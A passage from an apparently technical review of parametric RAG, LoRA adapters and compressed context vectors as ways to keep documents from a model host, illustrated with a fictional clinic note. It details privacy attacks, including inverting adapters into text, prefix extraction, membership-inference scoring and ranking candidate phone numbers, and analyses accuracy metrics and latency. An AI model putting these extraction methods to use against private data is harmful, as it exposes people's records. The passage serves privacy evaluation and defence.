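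Prefix attacks, in which the attacker supplies the start of a text and lets the model continue it, worked on both FedMosaic and text-based RAG. The score for target information was 29.53 with FedMosaic and 46.66 with RAG. FedMosaic's model repeated text less often, but the repeated passages were almost as long (22.22 against 23.58).

*FedMosaic* attributes some of the protection to rewriting, because an owner can tell the rewriting model to leave out details such as email addresses. The clinic could remove phone numbers from its training data this way, including from the question-answer pairs, but the nurse could then no longer get Joan Pettifer's number from the model. *FedMosaic* also argues that a prefix attacker has to know the training data. This is less of an obstacle at a clinic, because its notes may all begin with a name and "came in on", and an insurer with a copy of the referral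 letter would know even more of the text.

### Reading an adapter and running it

The strongest evidence against adapters comes from *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026), a study that aimed to turn adapters back into documents that people could inspect. The adapters were made from skill documents, which are instructions that teach a language model to do a type of task, such as reviewing code. Developers increasingly turn these documents into adapters to save context. The researchers had the adapter and the frozen base model but not the text, which is the same access a host has.

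A public generator made the adapters for Qwen3-8B, at rank 8 and with 21.8 million numbers each. For each of 37 test documents, the researchers listed the key instructions in advance, and a judge model decided whether the recovered document stated each one. A full match counted as 1 and a partial match as 0.5, so a writer that recovered three of ten instructions fully and two partly would score 40%. They compared three approaches:

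1. A network reads all the adapter's numbers and turns them into a prompt for a writer model.
2. The system subtracts the part that all adapters share, finds the vocabulary words towards which the remainder pushes the model, and looks up similar lines in other documents. A writer model works from these words and lines.
3. The system attaches the adapter to its base model, adds a second small adapter called the writer, and asks the combined model to write the document. Training on about 10,500 other documents adjusts only the writer.

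| Method | Right adapter | Another document's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Words and similar lines | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Running the adapter | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Running it, with the words and lines as well | 43.7% | 1.3% |

In the first row, the network that read the adapter's weights seemed to recover over a fifth of the instructions, but it did as well in the control, where it was given the wrong adapter, so it was writing plausible generic skill documents. When the model ran the adapter instead, the score depended almost entirely on having the right one.

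These scores are approximate. A second judge scored the running methods at about 60%, and the two judges agreed on only 272 of 485 verdicts. The original documents didn't support 39% of what the running methods wrote. An attacker who recovered a patient's note this way would get invented details mixed with real ones.

Reading the weights still revealed what a document was about. Of the 40 words most strongly associated with an adapter, 73% appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other test documents. Another network, given only the weights, matched all 37 adapters to the right document from 237 candidates. If the same methods worked on patients' notes, a host might learn that a note concerned diabetes without running the adapter.

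### Why running works better

A layer with an adapter attached takes a hidden state h and computes

(W + BA)h = Wh + B(Ah)

The adapter affects the model only through the second term. In the earlier example, Joan Pettifer's adapter had B = [1; 2] and A = [1 0]. If h is [3; 1], the adapter adds [3; 6], and if h is [0; 1], it adds nothing. Whether adding [3; 6] makes the model write "diabetes" depends on the base model's other weights. A network that takes only the adapter as input has to learn from examples how the adapter would affect the rest of the model's computation, whereas running the model with the adapter computes that effect directly.

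The numbers in an adapter are also misleading because different pairs of matrices can give the same update. For example, B = [2; 4] and A = [0.5 0] give the same update as the original pair, and therefore the same answers. Mansuri and colleagues point out that Parametric RAG starts each adapter from random values, so training twice on the same document produces two different adapters.

Generated adapters don't vary in this way, but Yang and colleagues found with *SHINE* that they can be too similar to one another. In the skill experiments, the average cosine similarity between two adapters was 0.88, and only 11.6% of their energy (the sum of their squared entries) was specific to one document.

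Swadha and colleagues measured how much each method learned from the adapter by comparing how well it predicted the document with the right adapter and with a wrong one. Reading the adapter's weights provided about one bit per 1,000 tokens, while identifying one of the 11,000 skills in the training set takes 13.4 bits. Running the adapter provided more than 5,000 bits, although this overstates the gain because a wrong adapter makes the model's predictions worse than they would be with no adapter.

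The adapter reduced the information needed to predict the document by about 2,000 bits in total, from about 2.5 bits per token to about 0.4. It therefore supplied around five-sixths of the information the model lacked, provided that the model received the correct earlier tokens at every step. When the model generated text on its own, early mistakes led to others, which helps explain why it recovered fewer than half of the instructions.

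This makes the DistilledPRAG result hard to interpret. An attack that reads the adapter's weights can fail completely even when the adapter contains most of the document.

### Adapters that recite and adapters that only answer

How an adapter is trained largely determines how easily an attacker can recover the document's wording. A reciting adapter is trained with the document's text as a target, so the model learns to produce that text. A behavioural adapter is trained by context distillation, as in Doc-to-LoRA, so the model learns to answer as if it had read the document, but the text is never a target.

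Swadha and colleagues made both types of adapter for 41 skill documents that were not in their writers' training data. The writers recovered 80% to 84% of the prose instructions from reciting adapters at rank 16 and 90% to 93% at rank 64. They needed no retraining, even though they had been trained on adapters from a generator and these adapters were made by ordinary training. An attacker therefore may not need examples made by the clinic's own method.

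The same writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the prose from behavioural adapters. They scored 8% with a wrong adapter, because many skill documents share boilerplate. But the behavioural adapters did contain useful information, since attaching them to the model without the document restored 47% to 58% of the improvement that the original document gave on 323 tasks.

The low recovery rate may partly reflect the writers' training, which used only adapters that stored their documents. In a smaller experiment, a writer trained on 45 behavioural adapters recovered 7.3% of held-out documents, compared with 1.2% when given a wrong adapter, but it memorised its training documents and the test covered only eight skills. A host might do better with thousands of behavioural adapters, which it could make from public documents if it had the generator or followed a published training recipe.

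Fine-tuning a generator on questions after training it to reproduce text doesn't seem to remove the text from its adapters, so designers should not assume that this second stage makes the adapters safe. The generator in the 37-document test had two versions. One was trained to store documents, and the other was trained further on agents' tasks, in which the document was no longer a target. The 38.7% in the table comes from the second version.

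### What each design's training predicts

No one has run this attack on the adapters built for RAG, so the third column below is an inference from how engineers train them.

| Design | Is the wording a training target? | What running the adapter would probably recover | What tests have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric RAG | Yes, in a rewritten version | Parts of the rewrite and its facts | No extraction test |
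| *FedMosaic* | Yes, in a rewritten version | Parts of the rewrites, from several documents | Prefix attacks recovered some text |
| DyPRAG | Yes, but the generator sees one vector per document | The subject and perhaps a few facts | No extraction test |
| *SHINE* | Yes, then answers | Much of the text | No extraction test |
| Internalizer | Yes, in the original words | Most of the text, up to 4,096 tokens | 84.9% of tokens correct, given the earlier ones |
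| Doc-to-LoRA and CLIK | No | Facts, in response to questions | Models answer questions about the document |
| DistilledPRAG | No | Facts, in response to questions | At most 9% ROUGE-2 recall |

Rewriting changes the sentences in the note about Joan Pettifer but keeps her name, diagnosis and phone number, so recovering the rewrite would be as harmful as recovering the note. Parametric RAG's short training at rank 2 gives some protection, but a rank-16 adapter in the skill experiments stored a 1,451-token document exactly after 25 training steps. Recovery also increased with rank, even though every reciting adapter reproduced its document perfectly.

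If the clinic joins several adapters instead of summing them, the host can run Joan Pettifer's adapter on its own, without the interference that affects the nurse's answers.

The Internalizer, which Devine and colleagues trained to reproduce documents, poses the clearest risk, and it works best on short documents. On held-out documents cut to 256 tokens, the model with the adapter predicted 92.6% of tokens correctly, compared with 57.5% for the base model. On old novels, which it hadn't trained on, the figures were 88.0% and 68.8%. The system also trains the model to reproduce a document identifier and position for each chunk. If the clinic used patient numbers as identifiers, the host might recover those as well.

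Devine and colleagues plan to fine-tune the generator on real tasks, starting from adapters that already hold every token. They expect this to teach the generator which tokens matter. The results for skill documents suggest that much of the text could remain in the adapters after this training.

DistilledPRAG's training is closer to that of a behavioural adapter, because none of its losses rewards writing the documents out. This is a reason to expect less verbatim leakage than from the Internalizer. But DistilledPRAG also uses a hidden-state loss, which may preserve more of the wording, and the behavioural adapters that Swadha and colleagues tested were not trained with a comparable loss.

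Chen and colleagues could settle much of this with the 30,000 documents and adapters they already have. They could attach each adapter to its base model, supply the placeholders, and train a small model to reproduce the document. One control would use an adapter from a different document, and another would use an adapter trained to recite its document. The test documents should contain random phone numbers and invented names, which the small model can't guess. Repeating the test on adapters trained without the hidden-state loss would show whether that loss makes them easier to invert.

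### Asking the adapted model

As with context vectors, the host can ask the model for Joan Pettifer's phone number without recovering the note, and so can any user whose access rights cover her adapter.

Mansuri and colleagues loaded a Doc-to-LoRA adapter made from an Italian recipe and asked the model which cheese the recipe used. The model answered "Pecorino Romano" without the recipe in its prompt. In their test with mixed physics papers, the adapted model reused the papers' words about as often as a model that read both papers as text. CLIK's success with invented facts also shows that a model can retrieve arbitrary details from an adapter.

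An average of many adapters can still reveal the subject their source documents share. Mansuri and colleagues grouped physics papers by subject, averaged each group's representations, and asked the resulting model to name the field. A panel of judge models accepted its answer for 73.3% of the real groups and none of the randomly assembled ones. A host that collected a month of adapters from a specialist clinic might use the same method to learn what the clinic's patients had in common.

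Swadha and colleagues showed that a questioner can also discover facts without knowing what to ask. They let an agent, a Claude model with tools, compare the base model with the adapted one and write instructions based on the differences. One adapter converted software commands into configuration files, following conventions that neither the base model nor the agent could have guessed. After the agent probed the adapter two to four times, its instructions led the base model to produce exactly the right file in 26% of cases, averaged over three runs. Instructions from a wrong adapter never produced the right file.

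For a household game that any competent player could work out, the agent did as well without the adapter. The adapter was most useful as a source when its content was arbitrary, as a patient's phone number is. It might be hard to recover the three sentences of Joan Pettifer's note from a behavioural adapter, but the training answers for such a short note would include almost all of its facts. A skill document is different because a model can follow its instructions without ever stating them.

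The host can also extract a detail that the model doesn't state correctly. It can write out all 10,000 possible endings of the phone number and rank them by the probability that the adapted model gives each one. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, measure this kind of leakage as exposure:

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true one)

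If the true ending ranks first, the exposure is the full 13.3 bits. If it ranks 100th, the exposure is 6.6 bits, and trying the numbers in ranked order still takes only 100 guesses. A random ranking gives about 1.4 bits on average.

Marek and colleagues hid random strings in a small part of the data they used to adapt a model, then tried to extract them. LoRA resisted this attack even without formal privacy protection. But their adapters were trained on large datasets in which the hidden strings were rare. An adapter trained on a single note has almost nothing else to learn, so we can probably infer little from their result about the clinic's adapters.

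### Checking whether a document is there

Membership inference is easier than extraction because the attacker only has to recognise a text. The host starts with a candidate, such as a referral letter, and checks whether the adapter makes the model better at predicting it:

score(x) = loss(x; θ) − loss(x; θ + Δθ)

Subtracting the adapted model's loss from the base model's corrects for text that is easy to predict anyway. Suppose the adapted model has an average loss of 1.0 on "Please call reception if you cannot attend" and 1.2 on the letter, while the base model's losses are 1.0 and 3.1. The letter then scores 1.9 and the standard sentence 0, even though the adapted model's loss is lower on the standard sentence.

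*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He et al., 2025) tested 15 attacks on LoRA adapters, assuming the attacker had both the adapter and the base model. Using the base model for comparison consistently made the attacks stronger. Although the adapters were trained cautiously to avoid memorisation, the best attack on Llama-2 reached an AUC of 0.721 to 0.775, where guessing gives 0.5. The highest figure was for medical questions. Leaving some layers out of training reduced the risk without making the model much less useful, as did dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter during training.

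Marek and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who also trains a comparison adapter on similar data. Without formal privacy protection, the average AUC against LoRA was 0.93 on data unlike the model's original training data and 1.00 on data similar to it. When the attacker used only the base model for comparison, the averages fell to 0.66 and 0.94. A host could train its own comparison adapters, but it would need documents resembling the clinic's notes to do it well.

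Both studies trained each adapter on many texts, so latent routing is the RAG design closest to what they tested. Its host holds the shared adapters from the start, so before anyone asked about Joan Pettifer, it could test whether they were trained on her letter. With FedMosaic, when someone asks about her, the host could receive an adapter trained on up to ten patients' notes and could check for the other patients' notes too.

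With one adapter per document, the nurse's question usually reveals whose note it is, so the host learns little from membership alone. The host can still compare versions of the note with different diagnoses, as it could with context vectors. It can compare them using the same score or, if the clinic uses a public generator, make an adapter from each version and check which one matches the clinic's.

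A user can't easily run these tests, because commercial services don't normally reveal a model's loss on a chosen text. But the attacks that ask ordinary questions and check the answers against a candidate document don't need the loss, and they don't need the passage to be in the context. If the adapted model answers questions about Joan Pettifer's note accurately, those attacks could work on it too.

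## Accuracy when the text is withheld

An adapter or a set of context vectors is useful to the clinic only if the nurse still gets the right answer. Several papers report that models answer as well or better without the plain text. Most of them measure this with F1 on questions about Wikipedia, and both the score and the questions can make a system that withholds the text look more accurate than it is.

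### The favourable results

Chen and colleagues tested DistilledPRAG on four public question sets, divided into eight groups of 300 questions. All the systems used the same three retrieved passages for each question. With Llama-3-8B, DistilledPRAG averaged an F1 of 36.1 out of 100, ahead of standard RAG (33.8), DyPRAG (29.6) and Parametric RAG (28.2).

| Questions | Standard RAG | DistilledPRAG |
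|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparison | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, bridge | 37.1 | 45.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, inference | 31.9 | 30.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, composition | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| HotpotQA, bridge | 33.6 | 26.9 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| PopQA | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 41.9 | 49.0 |
| Average | 33.8 | 36.1 |

DistilledPRAG and standard RAG each lead in four of the eight groups. Three of DistilledPRAG's wins come from 2WikiMultihopQA, and its generator was trained on documents from that dataset's training portion. Across the four groups from the other datasets, standard RAG averages 40.9 and DistilledPRAG 38.9. Standard RAG's clearest advantages are on HotpotQA's bridge questions, which require following a link from one article to another, and on PopQA's questions about obscure facts. A question about Joan Pettifer's phone number is more like a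 PopQA question than a comparison of two well-known films.

Standard RAG also did better on the 100 hard questions that required combining documents, but only narrowly, scoring 34.6 to DistilledPRAG's 30.9. On the newer Qwen3-14B, DistilledPRAG scored 25.4 on PopQA, compared with 38.2 for its competitor. Chen and colleagues label the competitor Parametric RAG in their table and standard RAG in their text, so it is unclear which system it was.

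The gains in *FedMosaic* are larger but come from a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Across the same eight types of question, FedMosaic averaged 32.3, against 25.0 for Parametric RAG and 21.5 for standard RAG. However, standard RAG could search only one institution's documents while FedMosaic drew on all of them, so part of the gain may come from having more documents. A baseline that sent plain passages from several institutions to the server scored only 20.0. The paper's headline gain of 10.9% is also relative. On PopQA, for example, a 10% gain means 23.7 against 21.5 for the strongest competitor.

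### How F1 rewards short answers

F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the answer's words that match the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the answer contains:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tang and colleagues give an example from a news story about an accident that injured the singer Tamar Braxton. The question is what she fractured, and the reference answer is "her nose". Standard RAG's answer was "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth". This includes the whole reference answer, so recall is 1, but only two of its ten words match, so precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. Parametric RAG's answer was "her nose", which scored 1.0. Without any documents, the model's answer was that she had fractured her ankle, which still scored 0.22 because the word "her" matched.

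Scoring by word overlap can rank a wrong medical answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference answer to the nurse's question is "type 2 diabetes". The correct reply "Her blood tests on 4 March confirmed type 2 diabetes" scores 0.46, while the wrong reply "type 1 diabetes" scores 0.67 because two of its three words match.

F1 favours adapters because many of them learn in training to answer briefly, while the model in standard RAG gets no such training and tends to add explanations. When DistilledPRAG scores higher than the standard RAG it was trained to imitate, one likely reason is that its answers better match the expected form.

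Zhong and colleagues show how large this effect can be. When they gave Qwen3-4B passages from SQuAD and asked questions about them, it averaged an F1 of 22.6. With an added instruction to output only the answer, it scored 71.1, although its answers contained slightly fewer of the correct words (89.6%, down from 93.9%). Without the instruction, their generator CLIK scored 24.5, higher than the model that could read the passage, but they don't treat this as evidence that an adapter matches the text. With the instruction, CLIK averaged 30.0 over six datasets, against 50.4 for the model with the text and 16.8 for the model with neither the text nor an adapter.

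Charakorn and colleagues found a similar distortion when they tested an older adapter generator, Generative Adapter, on Mistral-7B. On SQuAD, its ROUGE-L F1 was 0.632, compared with 0.519 for the model with the passage, but its recall was only 0.643, compared with 0.919. Its answers were therefore shorter and missed the facts more often. Doc-to-LoRA had a lower F1 (0.515) but a higher recall (0.835), so a clinic choosing by F1 would pick Generative Adapter, even though it gets more answers wrong.

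### Counting correct answers

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with answer-presence accuracy, which counts a response of any length as correct if it contains the right answer or an equivalent. The language model Qwen2.5-32B judged the responses, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 96.7% of a sample of 300. The researchers also removed worked examples from the prompts and from the adapters' training data, because the examples could teach the format of a dataset instead of the content of its documents.

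The table gives average accuracy on the same four question sets that Chen and colleagues used. Tang and colleagues could not test DyPRAG on the largest model because DyPRAG's developers have not released a generator for that model.

| Base model | No documents | Standard RAG | Parametric RAG | DyPRAG | Text and Parametric RAG adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 21.6 | 30.6 |
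| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 31.3 | 33.3 | not tested | 34.4 |

On the two small models, Parametric RAG's accuracy fell between that of standard RAG and that of the model with no documents. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was slightly more accurate than standard RAG, mainly because the retrieved text lowered standard RAG's accuracy. On ComplexWebQuestions, the model answered 33.7% of questions correctly with no documents, 26.0% with standard RAG, and 44.7% with Parametric RAG.

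These question sets are a poor test of whether an adapter contains its document, because Qwen2.5-7B could already answer many of the questions. Giving it the passages as text raised its average by only 3.5 points. An adapter that made the model answer more confidently from memory could do as well as one that held the text. Neither Chen and colleagues nor *FedMosaic* reports scores without documents, so their results don't show how much of the score depends on the documents.

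### News from after the training cutoff

To prevent models from answering from memory, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark called News25-QA. They collected 300 articles published in 2025, after the training cutoff of every model they tested, and split them into 807 passages. Qwen2.5-32B then wrote 600 questions, half about single facts and half requiring several facts from one article. The models received the correct passages directly, so retrieval errors could not affect the results.

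With Qwen2.5-7B, standard RAG answered 69.83% of the questions correctly and Parametric RAG answered 20.33%. With no documents, the model scored 15.83%, presumably by guessing and using background knowledge. The adapters therefore raised accuracy by only about 8% as much as the text did. On the questions that required several facts, the model scored 19.00% with the adapters and 18.00% without documents.

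Rakotonirina and colleagues' results with a single retrieved passage showed that adapters can hold more than this. Parametric RAG may train its adapters too lightly to store a news passage. Articles in News25-QA also average 2.7 passages, so the model often needed several adapters at once, and merging adapters loses facts.

DyPRAG did no better than giving the model no documents. It scored 9.16% against 8.50% on Llama-3.2-1B and 6.00% against 7.16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and neither difference was statistically significant.

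### One adapter for every document

Tang and colleagues looked for the reason in the adapters. If an adapter stores what its passage is about, two passages from the same article should produce more similar adapters than two from unrelated articles. They measured the cosine similarity between adapters and, for comparison, between the model's hidden states after reading each passage.

The hidden states clearly separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones. With Parametric RAG's adapters, the two groups also differed in the expected direction but overlapped heavily, so the adapters captured the subject only roughly. With DyPRAG, the two groups were almost indistinguishable, and nearly every pair of adapters was extremely similar. Tang and colleagues suspect that the generator has collapsed, meaning it produces much the same adapter whatever the input.

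High similarity between adapters is weak evidence of collapse on its own, because the adapters in Swadha and colleagues' study were also very similar to one another and still contained much of their documents. For DyPRAG, however, the accuracy results agree with the similarity results, and collapse is plausible because the method relies on a single vector per document.

Other generators could fail as DyPRAG did. An owner could send the host an adapter for every note and pass every privacy test without noticing that the adapters were nearly identical, because the model would still answer general questions well.

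### Which generators have passed a test of new facts

Zhong and colleagues wrote passages about fictional people, places and things, so the answers could not come from the model's training. They tested three generators with Qwen3-4B and retrained Doc-to-LoRA and *SHINE* for the test. The table shows their results beside those from News25-QA, which has different questions and base models.

| System | Base model | New facts | No documents | Text | Adapter only |
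|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric RAG | Qwen2.5-7B | 2025 news | 15.83 | 69.83 | 20.33 |
| DyPRAG | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2025 news | 7.16 | 64.00 | 6.00 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Qwen3-4B | Fictional passages | 1.3 | 91.4 | 44.9 |
| *SHINE* | Qwen3-4B | Fictional passages | 1.3 | 91.4 | 54.6 |
| CLIK | Qwen3-4B | Fictional passages | 1.3 | 91.4 | 67.4 |

CLIK closed about 73% of the accuracy gap between a model with no documents and one given the text, so a generator can put new facts into an adapter in one pass. The model with the adapter still got a third of the answers wrong, compared with fewer than a tenth for the model given the text. That is too many errors for a nurse to rely on it for a diagnosis, especially because its wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

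Doc-to-LoRA recalled a hidden number almost perfectly but did less well on ordinary questions about long documents. Charakorn and colleagues compared its scores with those of the same model reading as much of the document as would fit in its context window. Doc-to-LoRA reached 86% of the comparison score on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only 48% on MultiFieldQA and 53% on QASPER, which asks about research papers. The generator was not trained on documents that long.

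Chen and colleagues did not test DistilledPRAG on facts that its base model, Llama-3-8B, couldn't know. All the question sets draw on public knowledge, much of which the model could have learned in training. When they replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, the scores fell but did not collapse, which suggests that the documents contribute to the score but a good part of it doesn't depend on them. DistilledPRAG does badly on PopQA, where memory helps least, so its accuracy on private notes could be well below its average.

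### Sending the text as well

In Tang and colleagues' tests, models answered most accurately when they had both the text and Parametric RAG's adapters. On News25-QA, this combination raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 69.83% with the text alone to 77.16%. In a test of 900 questions with passages deliberately altered to contradict what the model had learned in training, the model followed the passage most often with both the text and the adapter, less often with the text alone, and least often with the adapter alone.

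The adapter seems to help the model use the text. Tang and colleagues measured how far each feed-forward network shifted the model's next-word prediction and found that adapters increased the shift mainly in the last layers. They infer that the adapter gives the model a general sense of the document, which helps the model pick out the right details from the passage.

Part of the benefit does not come from the document, though. DyPRAG's adapters contain almost nothing specific to a passage, yet adding them to the text raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the news questions from 64.0% to 69.5%. Tang and colleagues also trained one general adapter on 400 question-answering examples and used it for every question. On 2WikiMultihopQA with the correct passages supplied, adding it to the text raised the same model's accuracy from 28.3% to 47.3%, compared with 40.0% for text with document adapters.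 On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B, document adapters did clearly better, at about 80% against 73% for text with the general adapter.

The combination defeats the purpose for a clinic that wants to hide its notes from the host, because the host would hold Joan Pettifer's note as both text and weights.

### Context vectors that match the text

Context vectors have performed better relative to the text than adapters have. The strongest results come from the 2026 system DEX-Comp. Guo and colleagues compared it with other compressors on five sets of general-knowledge questions, using Mistral-7B to answer. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each answer was correct, so answer length affected the scores less than it would with F1. The table shows average accuracy with five retrieved passages.

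| What Mistral-7B reads | Compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, after reinforcement learning | None | 76.8 |
| DEX-Comp | 16 times | 72.5 |
| Full text | None | 70.5 |
| DEX-Comp | 128 times | 68.5 |
| PISCO | 16 times | 67.7 |
| ICAE | 4 times | 55.4 |
| xRAG | 128 times | 49.0 |

DEX-Comp scored two points higher than the model given the full text with five passages, and 72.0 against 69.5 with thirty. But DEX-Comp had trained on the training portions of these question sets, and the full-text model had not. When Guo and colleagues gave the full-text model the same reinforcement learning with five passages, it scored 76.8, more than four points above DEX-Comp. They could not repeat this with thirty passages because the training ran out of memory.

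With that correction, vectors still lose far less accuracy than adapters, at least on these questions. They also supply facts the model lacked. Of the questions Mistral-7B got wrong with no documents, DEX-Comp answered 55% correctly with vectors for thirty passages, a higher rate than with the full text. This is stronger evidence than an average score, but the test is less strict than one on invented facts, because training on similar questions could also have improved the answers.

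Medical text may be harder. Guo and colleagues tested DEX-Comp on three question sets it was not trained on. It did better than the full text on Covid-19 questions and fact-checking, but worse on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions written by experts.

Among these papers, only Chen and colleagues compare adapters and vectors directly. With Mistral-7B, DistilledPRAG averaged an F1 of 23.1, PISCO 21.6 and standard RAG 20.6. A gap that small could come from answer length, so it doesn't show which method keeps more of a document.

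### Fidelity and leakage

The host can question the model just as the nurse does, so the model's accuracy on facts it didn't already know also measures how much leaks to the host. If CLIK's result held for the clinic's notes, a host that asked about each fact would get the right answer about two thirds of the time. With DyPRAG, both the host and the nurse would learn almost nothing.

The targeted attacks on FedMosaic in the previous section may have failed partly because its adapters held little of the documents' content. FedMosaic trains its adapters with Parametric RAG's procedure, which raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on the news questions only from 8.5% to 13.5%. The same doubt applies to the reconstruction attack on DistilledPRAG. No one has measured both accuracy on new facts and recovery of the text with the same adapters, so we can't tell whether the adapters protect the documents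 or just fail to retain them.

Questions about Wikipedia can make a system look more accurate and more private than it is. The model can answer many of them from memory, so it can score well even if the adapter contains little for an attacker to find. Joan Pettifer's note is different, because the model may know what type 2 diabetes is, but it can learn that she has it only from what the clinic sends. A test with invented patients would show how accurate the system really is and how much it leaks.

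Sending a smaller representation of a document doesn't reliably remove the sensitive information. CLIK's smaller version, which generates only part of each adapter, lost 2.1 points on SQuAD, where most answers are single facts from the passage, and 5.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts. A document owner who chose it for privacy would give up some reasoning while still sending most of the individual facts. DEX-Comp lost more on obscure facts. Compressing 128 times instead of 16 lowered its score by two points on TriviaQA, a general quiz, and by nine on PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts.

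A larger embedding or adapter usually gives more accurate answers. Raising the rank of Doc-to-LoRA's adapters from 8 to 16 increased its score on SQuAD from 81% to 90% of the score the model gets when given the passage. On DROP, a test that involves arithmetic, it rose from 66% to 71%, but it did not improve on a third test, ROPES. Higher ranks also help an attacker, at least with the reciting adapters that Swadha and colleagues tested.

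Accuracy depends less on exposing a document's wording than on exposing its facts. Swadha and colleagues' behavioural adapters kept much of a document's usefulness while revealing very little of its prose, which would suit a publisher protecting its text better than a clinic protecting patients' information.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that withholding the text "inevitably introduces a privacy-utility tradeoff", but the clinic doesn't have to accept that tradeoff for the whole note. Its software still has the text, so it can leave out the phone number, 555-0142, which the model doesn't need to answer the nurse's question, and show it to her directly from the record. The host would then receive the diagnosis, which the model does need, but not the phone number.

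## Speed, storage and network traffic

A model that reads only the nurse's question should answer sooner than one that also reads three passages. But with adapters, someone has to prepare the documents in advance or generate an adapter when the question arrives, then send the result to the host and load it into the model. Published timings often cover only some of these steps.

### Four systems on one machine

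Chen and colleagues ran four systems on the same hardware, with Llama-3-8B and three retrieved passages per question.

| System | Extra time when documents are new | Time per question | Share of that time spent loading adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | None | 0.52 s | None |
| DyPRAG | None | 0.80 s | 38.9% |
| DistilledPRAG | None | 0.81 s | 6.9% |
| Parametric RAG | About 100 s | 1.18 s | 33.9% |

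Standard RAG was the fastest method, including with a 1-billion-parameter model, where it took 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.30 for DistilledPRAG, 0.52 for DyPRAG and 0.60 for Parametric RAG.

Parametric RAG and DyPRAG spend over a third of their time on loading because they handle a separate adapter for each passage, while DistilledPRAG makes only one. If the loading shares apply to the 8-billion-parameter model, loading took about 0.40 seconds for Parametric RAG, 0.31 for DyPRAG and 0.06 for DistilledPRAG. Even without loading, Parametric RAG would have taken 0.78 seconds, longer than standard RAG. A modern GPU can probably read three short passages so quickly that skipping them saves almost no time.

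DistilledPRAG replaces the notes with an equal number of placeholders, so 400 tokens of notes still fill 400 positions, and attention compares positions whether they hold words or placeholders. The host therefore does all the work of standard RAG, and the generator adds more. The host also can't process a row of placeholders once and reuse the result, because each new adapter changes the hidden states. Chen and colleagues accept the delay because they wanted to match RAG's accuracy without plaintext, not to make it faster.

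### When preparation pays for itself

Preparing an adapter in advance can save time overall only if each later question is faster than it would have been with text:

questions needed = preparation time / (time per question with text − time per question with adapters)

With Chen and colleagues' figures, the denominator is 0.52 − 1.18 = −0.66. Each question adds 0.66 seconds to the 100 seconds spent on preparation, so that time is never recovered.

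Su and colleagues, who designed Parametric RAG, got the opposite result with the same model. On 2WikiMultihopQA, an answer took 3.03 seconds with text and 2.34 seconds with adapters, plus 0.32 seconds to merge and load them. On ComplexWebQuestions, the times were 2.82 seconds and 2.07 plus 0.32. They report that adapters were 1.29 and 1.36 times as fast as text, but these ratios leave out merging and loading. Including that time lowers them to 1.14 and 1.18. Adapters then save 0.37 to 0.43 seconds per question, so recovering 100 seconds of preparation would take roughly 230 to 270 questions about the same documents. This is only a rough guide because the preparation time comes from a different machine. Joan Pettifer's note might come up a few times a year, so recovering that time could take decades.

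Su and colleagues also compare the two methods by counting tokens, and conclude that Parametric RAG takes less computation once there are more than twice as many questions as documents. Preparation takes about 12 tokens of work for each token in the document, and they assume that each question retrieves six documents, so 12/6 = 2. Their own experiments retrieved three, which doubles the requirement to four questions per document. A clinic with 200,000 notes would need 800,000 questions, and each corrected note would have to be prepared again, which would take more questions to offset. The count also treats writing a token as equal to reading one, although a GPU reads many tokens at once and writes them one at a time.

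The most favourable timings come from Su, Mo and colleagues, who used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Parametric RAG took 15.18 seconds to prepare each document and then answered in 0.56 seconds, against 1.20 seconds for standard RAG. Each question used three documents, so the faster answers would make up for the preparation time after about 71 questions on the same three. Their own system, Poly-PRAG, took 4.83 seconds per document and answered in 0.40 seconds, which would reduce that number to about 18.

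Both calculations are probably too generous. Parametric RAG's 0.56 seconds is the same time the model took with no documents, which suggests that it excludes loading time. Poly-PRAG was faster still, even though it does more work than a model with no documents, so its answers were probably shorter. Tan and colleagues found that DyPRAG also gives shorter responses, and they count this as a saving. Answer length therefore distorts these timings much as it distorts F1, and a host could get some of the same speedup by telling a standard RAG system to be brief.

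### Long documents and repeated questions

The time saved grows with the amount of text the model no longer has to read. Guo and colleagues measured the delay before the first word of an answer, using Mistral-7B on batches of eight questions, after DEX-Comp had compressed the passages 16-fold.

| Passages per question | Delay with text | Delay with vectors | Peak memory with text | Peak memory with vectors |
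|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 s | 0.08 s | 16.1 GB | 14.2 GB |
| 15 | 1.63 s | 0.13 s | 26.9 GB | 14.5 GB |
| 30 | 4.78 s | 0.20 s | 59.3 GB | 14.8 GB |

When the number of passages rose from five to 30, the text version's computation grew about sixfold, but its delay grew almost thirteenfold. Rising memory use may explain part of the difference.

These figures leave out the compression itself, which happens once per document. To compress a passage of L tokens, a model as large as the reader processes the passage and L/16 memory tokens, or 17L/16 in all. Each time the system retrieves the passage, the reader then processes L/16 tokens instead of L. After two retrievals, the total is 19L/16 tokens with compression and 2L with plain text, so compression should reduce the total from the second retrieval on. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found PISCO slower than standard RAG with three passages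 on Mistral-7B, at 0.92 seconds against 0.76. If they compressed the passages at query time, that would explain the result.

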